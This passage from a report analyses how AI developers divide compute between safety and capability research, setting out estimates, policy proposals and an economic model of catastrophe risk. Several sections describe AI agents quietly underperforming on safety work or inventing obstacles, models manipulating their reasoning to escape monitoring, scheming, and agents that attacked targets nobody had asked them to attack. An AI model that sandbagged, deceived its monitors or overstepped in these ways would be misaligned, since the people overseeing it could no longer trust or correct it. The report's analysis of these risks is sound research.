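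Doubling overall progress would take a much larger increase in labour if nothing else changed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, put the necessary increase at perhaps tenfold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast, since training compute contributes the rest of the progress. If labour and experiments matter about equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She then raises the estimate because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. With Greenblatt's exponents and no allowance for harder ideas, labour would have to rise about 5.3 times.

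These estimates fall considerably if Anthropic also gave its researchers more compute. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it had good reason to. When agents make it easier to produce ideas and code, each chip available for testing them becomes more valuable. In Greenblatt's formula, a developer whose researchers become K times as productive should also use K times as much research compute, if the price of compute stays the same. Algorithms would then improve 2.5 times as fast with 2.5 times the labour, because research compute would have grown by the same factor.

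In that case, progress rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45, so labour accounts for 55 percent of the growth, measured in logarithms, and compute for 45 percent. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary written by a Claude model, Tadepalli applies this ratio to METR's 80 percent. AI labour then accounts for 44 percent of the acceleration and research compute for 36 percent, with 20 percent unexplained.

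Research compute also covers experiments, so METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle the question. Some of the employees METR interviewed support Tadepalli's account. One said that researchers were now limited by ideas and compute, and no longer by code. Another said that people could try ten ideas to see which worked.

But Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. He has no measurement of how much the company added beyond its earlier trend, and his percentages depend heavily on that amount.

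Tadepalli assumes that extra compute always costs the same, which he admits is probably wrong. Anthropic has to buy more chips or take them from customers and training runs, and each batch is likely to cost more than the last. If research compute grew only by K^x, labour's share of the joint contribution would be 0.55/(0.55 + 0.45x). That share reaches 80 percent when x is about 0.3, meaning that Anthropic made less than a third of the adjustment that would be optimal in the simple model. Tadepalli calculates that the marginal cost of compute would have to rise about 2.5 times with every doubling to produce this result. He doubts that Anthropic was simply slow to adjust, because leading developers constantly reconsider how to allocate their chips.

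Labour's share of the joint contribution also depends on the exponents. If labour's exponent were 0.9, its share would be 90 percent even if compute grew in full proportion. Tadepalli thinks such a high exponent is unlikely because developers spend less on research staff than on research compute, which they would hardly do if labour contributed nine times as much.

METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. If Anthropic added compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI caused nearly all of the acceleration in the sense that it wouldn't have happened otherwise. But someone deciding how to divide chips needs to know what would have happened if research compute had followed its earlier trend. Tadepalli concludes that much of the acceleration would not have happened, so he favours regulation that restricts research compute. If he is right, a safety team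 that gets the same agents as everyone else but no additional compute will fall behind.

### Does safety get its share of the new labour?

Published figures don't show much about how automated research changes the split between capability and value training. OpenAI sorts its agents' work by phase, such as designing experiments, writing code or analysing results, and each phase can serve safety or capability. Its heaviest users use agents far more than its median user does, so a team's share of the agent labour could be very different from its share of the staff. Anthropic's two July figures, 12% for AI-driven research and 6% for safety, don't show how much of the AI-driven research was about safety.

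Both companies say they want agents to do alignment research. Pachocki writes that developers must direct automated research towards new insights and theories of alignment, and use them to build the safety case for each more capable model. He says that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research if it focused on this more, but that it gives this lower priority because automated alignment research is more urgent. He also warns that alignment may not advance far enough ahead of general intelligence.

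An experiment at Anthropic gives some grounds for the hope. In April 2026, the company published results from an experiment in which Claude agents worked on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined running time. Their compute cost about $18,000, or $22.50 per agent-hour.

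However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic releases. The price suggests that a lack of compute isn't always what holds safety research back. Anthropic probably spent more than $20 million a week on compute for safety work in mid-2026, enough for about a thousand such projects, but finding a thousand safety problems with a trustworthy score would be much harder than paying for the compute.

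Capability research has many more tasks whose results an agent can measure. An agent that tries to make training code faster can time the result, and Anthropic uses this task to test new models. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast. Less than a year later, Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. There is no comparable measure of whether a model would stay honest when it believed nobody was watching. Even if a developer gave capability and value training research the same number of agents, capability research would probably gain more.

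People have little time to check the safety results themselves. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for closer inspection, and about 50 of the most serious reach a human reviewer, according to IT之家. Reviewing a research result usually takes longer than reading a transcript. As agents produce more safety research, other models will have to judge a growing share of it.

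### If agents do worse work on safety

Even with a fair share of the agents, safety research would benefit less if the agents did worse work on it. Some safety research sounds harmful, such as teaching models to evade monitors in order to test the monitors. A model trained to avoid harm might openly refuse such a task, and the researchers would then know the work hadn't been done. It might also put in less effort without reporting it.

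A model that quietly underperforms could be hard to catch. OpenAI relies mainly on reading a model's written reasoning to see how its training carries over to new situations, but Pachocki writes that this is becoming less dependable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and can do more without reasoning in writing.

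Suppose agents did all of a safety team's work but got half as much done per hour as they would on capability research. Under Greenblatt's formula, the team would make 68 percent of the progress it would have made without that gap. To make up the loss, the team would need either twice as many hours of agent labour or about 2.3 times as much compute for experiments. The loss would be smaller if people did part of the work or if agents were less productive on only some tasks.

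Such a gap would not change a developer's published safety share, because the share would count GPU-hours the same way whether an agent tried or quietly gave up. Compute assigned to safety may therefore produce less work than the percentage suggests.

An agent that invents an obstacle may do more harm than the lost output, because researchers may conclude that a good method doesn't work and stop pursuing it. More compute for the same agent wouldn't correct that mistake. A developer could look for the problem by giving each new model the same kind of task twice, described once as safety research and once as capability research, and comparing the results.

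## How large should the safety share be?

The clearest numerical proposals would give safety a quarter or a third of some total. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, and OpenAI's disputed 2023 pledge was for 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. Supporters of the proposed figures argue from analogy, from judgements about danger, or from an economic model whose inputs are also judgements. None of the figures is based on a measurement of how much a given amount of safety research reduces risk.

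### Proposals for a minimum share

In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued that safety research was lagging. According to Gan, they called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, the best-known figure for the safety share. Budgets include salaries as well as chips, and "safety and ethical use" covers more than safety research, so a developer could meet this target without giving safety a third of its research compute. If Anthropic applied the target to research compute, its safety share would have to grow more than fivefold, from roughly $23–34 million a week to $130–190 million at its mid-2026 spending.

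In August 2026, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, AI Futures Project) proposed ways to delay AI above a given level of capability in order to minimise existential risk. According to Gan's summary, the proposals include minimum compute shares for customers and for transparent safety research, limits on which model a company may use for research, and a monthly ceiling on risk. Compute that serves customers can't train a stronger model, so the customer minimum also limits capability research. If the minimums were 40 percent for customers and 15 percent for safety (invented figures), capability research could use at most 45 percent. Lifland and colleagues call their ideas tentative and say they worked them out in about a week.

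Dean and Larsen, also of the AI Futures Project, want to limit capability work directly. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use the time to set up more durable rules.

Such a cap could greatly raise safety's share of research without adding much safety work. Their illustrative example cuts capability work from 66 to 20 percent of all compute, while other research rises from 4 to 11 percent. Because total research and development shrinks so much, other research goes from 6 to 37 percent of it. If all of that other research concerned safety, the developer would pass the one-third mark mostly by doing less capability research.

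*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes tying the safety share to capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Developers would have to give safety 25 percent of compute by the time models score 205, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The 25 percent figure comes from nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20–30 percent of a plant's capital costs.

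The threshold of 205 appears to be set where an AI attack would do about as much damage as the worst nuclear accident. ptd puts the damage from that accident at $700 billion and from the worst AI attack so far at $3–6 billion, and assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 is 7.2 doublings, or a factor of about 150, which would raise the damage from an AI attack to $440–880 billion.

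ptd admits that this is heavily simplified. The nuclear comparison is also weak because a power company buys safety equipment that engineers already know how to build, whereas much of an AI developer's safety budget would pay for research that might fail. But ptd's main argument is political. The post calls 25 percent obviously not enough, and proposes it as a commitment that companies might accept and that could prepare the way for stricter ones.

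| Proposal | Share | Of what | As models become more capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024 | At least a third for safety and ethical use | Research and development budgets | The share stays the same |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Minimums for customers and for safety research | Compute | A monthly risk ceiling also applies |
| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | At most 15% for capability work | Compute | More durable rules replace the cap |
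| ptd, November 2026 | 25% for safety at 205 ECI points | Compute | The share rises |

### Slowing down to give safety research more time

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing capability progress and spending the time gained on safety research. Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about the pace. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps build its successors. The second is that the agents in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

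Amodei's plan has three steps: outside evaluators in each company, coordination among companies in democracies, and an attempt at global coordination. The plan does not set a safety share. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to addressing risks, but he includes informing the public in those efforts.

Extra time can increase the amount of safety research even if the share stays the same. Suppose a dangerous level of capability is a year away, safety gets a constant share of compute, and total compute doubles every six months. If developers delay that level by a year, safety researchers will have had five times as much compute in total by the time it arrives as they would have had without the delay.

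Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes AI can be built safely. They disagree mostly about how hard alignment is. If alignment takes a decade, even a third of research compute for two years may not be enough.

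### Can safety research use more compute?

Some safety research needs very little compute, as Anthropic's experiments with small datasets showed. If most useful safety work is like this, a developer that had to use a third of its research compute for safety might run large experiments just to reach the target.

In a March 2026 blog post, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave a reason to expect more demand for compute. He thinks models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, including in how well they follow their specifications, but that they are improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Models are still sometimes dishonest, exploit flaws in their rewards and fail under deliberate attacks, and developers are far from the reliability that high-stakes uses require.

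Barak doubts that one clever idea will fix this. He wants ways to "productively scale up compute" to improve honesty, monitoring, how well models follow people's intent, and the alignment of many agents working together. That will take repeated experiments, and experiments with large groups of agents use a lot of inference. The Hugging Face incident, months after his post, involved such a group. But the word "productively" implies that developers still have to find methods that get better with more compute.

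A related worry is that the field has too few people and ideas to use a much larger share well. This was reasonable in 2023, when Leike said that no existing method was ready to run at scale. Amodei also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently as agents. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He says today's models offer almost endless material for this research.

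Extra material resources do not add researchers, but AI agents could do part of the work, at least on problems where results can be scored reliably. Barak expects agents to help but rejects the idea that current alignment is good enough to leave the rest to them. Meanwhile, companies will keep using AI for higher-stakes work, including capability research. Raising the minimum safety share in steps, as ptd suggests, would give safety teams time to hire and plan larger experiments.

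The hardest objection to any fixed share is that safety and capability may advance together, as Pachocki says of RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring. Counting only pure safety work toward the share could steer researchers away from such projects, but if mixed work also counts, the share could end up speeding up capability progress.

Past examples may overstate how closely capability and value training will stay linked. OpenAI had a commercial reason to develop RLHF. A company gains less from making sure a model behaves well when it believes nobody is watching, because customers rarely see the difference. Pachocki himself doesn't trust general progress to solve alignment.

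### Relabelling and competition

A company that must reach a fixed safety share can do so by relabeling its work instead of changing it. In the earlier example of six jobs, the safety share of the same compute ranged from 2 to 16 percent, depending on the rules for classifying the jobs. Dean and Larsen warn that such misclassification can happen without deliberate deception. A manager whose project helps both safety and capability has an incentive to label it as safety to help the company meet its target.

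Outside auditing would reduce the problem, especially for a large minimum. If auditors could be wrong by up to 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported 25 percent for safety would be using at least 19 percent for it, while one that reported 5 percent might be using none. However, a high minimum also gives companies more reason to relabel other work as safety.

A developer that spends more on safety may also lose customers to competitors or fall behind them technically. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. Frontier developers have to earn a profit on that investment, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations in the trillions. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Mills that the top companies should use none of their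 computing power to improve models.

What a developer gives up depends on where it finds the extra safety compute. If it serves fewer customers, it loses revenue but can improve its models on schedule. If it does less capability research, its models arrive later, though growing compute shortens the delay. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan's paper on competing developers, points out that a developer that slows down has more compute by the time it reaches each later level of capability. In his related model of a single developer, halving capability research would delay an 18-month programme by 7.5 months if compute did not grow, and by about 4 months if it did, which is still a long time in this market.

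Amodei argues that competition can also promote safety, in what he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from a chief executive whose company benefits from the story. A practice that attracts recruits may also be a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a quarter of a company's compute.

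A requirement that applied to every developer would remove much of the disadvantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that technology companies pursue profit unless regulation changes their incentives. He thinks Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that it should be trusted to set the pace. Amodei also wants governments to make other companies match Anthropic's commitments. But President Trump has said he won't slow AI down, and a US requirement wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower US progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

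### Letting results decide

A regulator could judge a model by its safety instead of by the developer's spending. Pachocki writes that developers' confidence in safety has to limit how far they scale their systems. He wants to turn companies' voluntary frameworks into safety standards that a developer must meet before it continues, and he wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce them. Under this approach, a developer that spent 3 percent of its compute on safety could go ahead if it met the standard, but it would have to wait if it failed, even if it had spent 40 percent.

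This approach has advantages over a fixed share. It rewards efficient methods, such as repairing faulty training environments. It gives companies no reason to relabel capability research as safety. If alignment became harder as models improved, spending would have to rise, and no one would need to predict by how much.

However, the approach needs evidence that people can trust. In a common version, a company must convince outside auditors that a model won't cause harm or escape human control. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on much as before with official approval.

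Westover's other main objection is that a rule focused on releasing models could take effect too late. Thieves might steal a company's new algorithms even if the company never released a dangerous model. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. This objection applies less to Pachocki's version, which covers continued development as well as release.

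Tests of alignment may also become less reliable just as they become more important. Barak was encouraged that models didn't yet show much scheming, meaning hidden pursuit of their own aims, because this let developers use models to monitor other models. He wrote that if models began to scheme more, it would be hard even to measure alignment. A minimum share for safety can't show that a model is safe, but it can fund research into better tests. The two kinds of rule are compatible, and a minimum share seems most useful while the tests are still poor.

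### Gan's model of the choice

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled mathematically who should give up compute for safety. The model covers one developer's takeoff period, from AI that can automate coding to AI that surpasses top human experts in every domain. The developer divides its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i), so x + s + i = 1. At full speed, the shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent, and the period lasts 18 months. Total compute, K, doubles every six months.

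Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a rate of φ(F) × √(xK), where xK is the amount of capability research. Because of the square root, halving that research slows progress at a given moment by about 29 percent. The factor φ grows tenfold over the period because better models speed up research.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. Each month adds

0.0861 × (½ + ½ × √(s/0.05))

to the stock. Half of the learning at the starting share happens without dedicated compute, for example when staff study models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

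The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. At each moment the hazard, or rate of danger, is

[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the danger from having models of a given capability, which accumulates each month. The second, k, is the danger from training more capable models, which depends on how far capability advances, not on how long that takes. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. At the starting safety share, about eight months of research halves the hazard. H is the total hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

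A regulator then chooses the shares that minimize this probability, subject to two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the developer. Customers may lose no more than a set amount of service, which in the main case is 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the period, or about two months' worth.

Extra safety compute can come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers leaves capability progress on schedule, while taking one percentage point from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up but also prolongs exposure to dangerous models. In Gan's main case, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so a point taken from capability research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than a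 point taken from customers.

But slowing capability research also hurts customers, because they wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research no longer needs once the period ends. Gan calls customers' gain from the period ending a month earlier the value of finishing. This value determines which source of compute can be used with less loss.

| What customers can use after the takeoff period | Hazard reduction per unit of service lost: compute from customers | Compute from capability research | Cheaper source |
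|---|---|---|---|
| All the freed compute, so their share rises to 95% | 0.084 | 0.062 | Customers |
| None of it, so their share stays at 45% | 0.084 | 0.111 | Capability research |

Taking compute from customer services does the same harm as taking it from capability research if customers' share after the period is 63.5 percent. This threshold rises as customers give up more service, because each further cut to their remaining compute hurts them more. Once the permitted loss exceeds about 30 percent of services, taking the next unit from capability research does less harm, even if customers could use all the compute that research frees.

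### How much safety the model buys

The value customers get from their compute grows with its square root, so losing 11.5 percent of the value means keeping 0.885², or 78 percent, of the compute. Customers' share of compute falls from 45 to 35.2 percent, and safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent. If the developer holds these shares constant, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If it concentrates the extra safety research early in the period, the probability falls to 51 percent with the same loss of service. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

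Gan also starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, which concentrating safety research early cuts to 14 percent. The drop is smaller in percentage points, but in both cases the policy removes nearly half of the total hazard, H. The starting probability affects the scale of the danger but not which source of compute is cheaper.

The table shows how larger constant safety shares perform when all the extra compute comes from customers and capability research stays at 50 percent. The shares follow from Gan's formula for the value of services.

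| Customer services given up | Safety share of all compute | Safety share of research compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% | 75% |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 23% | 58% |
| 34.5% | 30.7% | 38% | 41% |
| 69.1% | 45.7% | 48% | 31% |

A third of research compute would fall between the second and third rows. The model doesn't identify it as the right amount, because each increase in the safety share improves safety further but sacrifices more service. The first ten or so points added to the share lower the probability by 17 points, while the last 15 lower it by only 10. The right share depends on how much service the regulator is willing to give up.

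A different goal can justify a much larger share. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a regulator can promise both a limit on risk and a deadline for development. One of its policies gives 40.1 percent of compute to safety, 38.9 percent to customers and 21 percent to capability research.

### Which assumptions drive the numbers

Gan calibrated the model to the AI Futures Project's judgements. The 18-month period and the 75 percent probability come from its worked example, as does a 40 percent probability if developers have to make a safety case before they proceed. Gan treated that rule as a 12-month pause at the start, and chose the productivity of safety research so that the pause cut the probability from 75 to 40 percent. The fall to 51 percent isn't evidence that safety research works, because Gan built its effectiveness into the model. He says the numbers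 aren't estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

The model also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does, perhaps because very capable AI that is still under control can help to align its successors. This assumption greatly affects the results. In one test where the danger continues after takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 99.25 percent under the constant shares Gan selects.

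The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much compute capability research uses at the start. If its share is above 64 percent, the extra compute should come from research rather than from customers, however much compute customers could use, because losing one percentage point delays progress less when the research share is larger. According to Anthropic's accounts, at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. Gan concludes from those figures that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. But the other 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

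Gan also tested what happens if a regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how safety research works, comparing 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research doesn't also advance capability, the fixed shares did at most 0.28 percentage points worse than the best constant shares chosen with full knowledge. When safety research does advance capability, the loss reached 5.9 points in the main case. Safety work that also improves models causes less delay and costs customers less, so a regulator who knew this would have required more of it. In this model, Pachocki's point about intertwined progress supports a larger safety share.

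All of this assumes the regulator can see how the developer uses its compute and can enforce the division. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

### Should the share rise or fall as models improve?

ptd proposes raising safety's share as capability rises, because more capable models can do more damage. In Gan's model, however, the best customer-funded policy starts safety at more than a third of all compute, then lowers its share until it reaches the 5 percent minimum halfway up the capability scale.

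In Gan's model, knowledge protects against all the danger that comes after it is gained, so knowledge gained near the end protects against very little. Compute for customers also becomes more valuable as models improve. The safety share reaches its minimum at about month 15, but total compute has grown almost sixfold by then, so the amount of compute for safety falls only a little.

Early spending loses much of its advantage if safety research becomes far more productive as models improve. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests that this has already happened once, since work on the weak models of 2023 could reveal little about today's agents. Automated alignment research could raise productivity again. Gan calculates that safety research would have to become more than three times as productive over the takeoff period before it could make sense to raise safety's share relative to customers'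 share, and even that might not be enough. Danger that continued after the takeoff period would also weaken the case for spending early, because late research could still protect against it.
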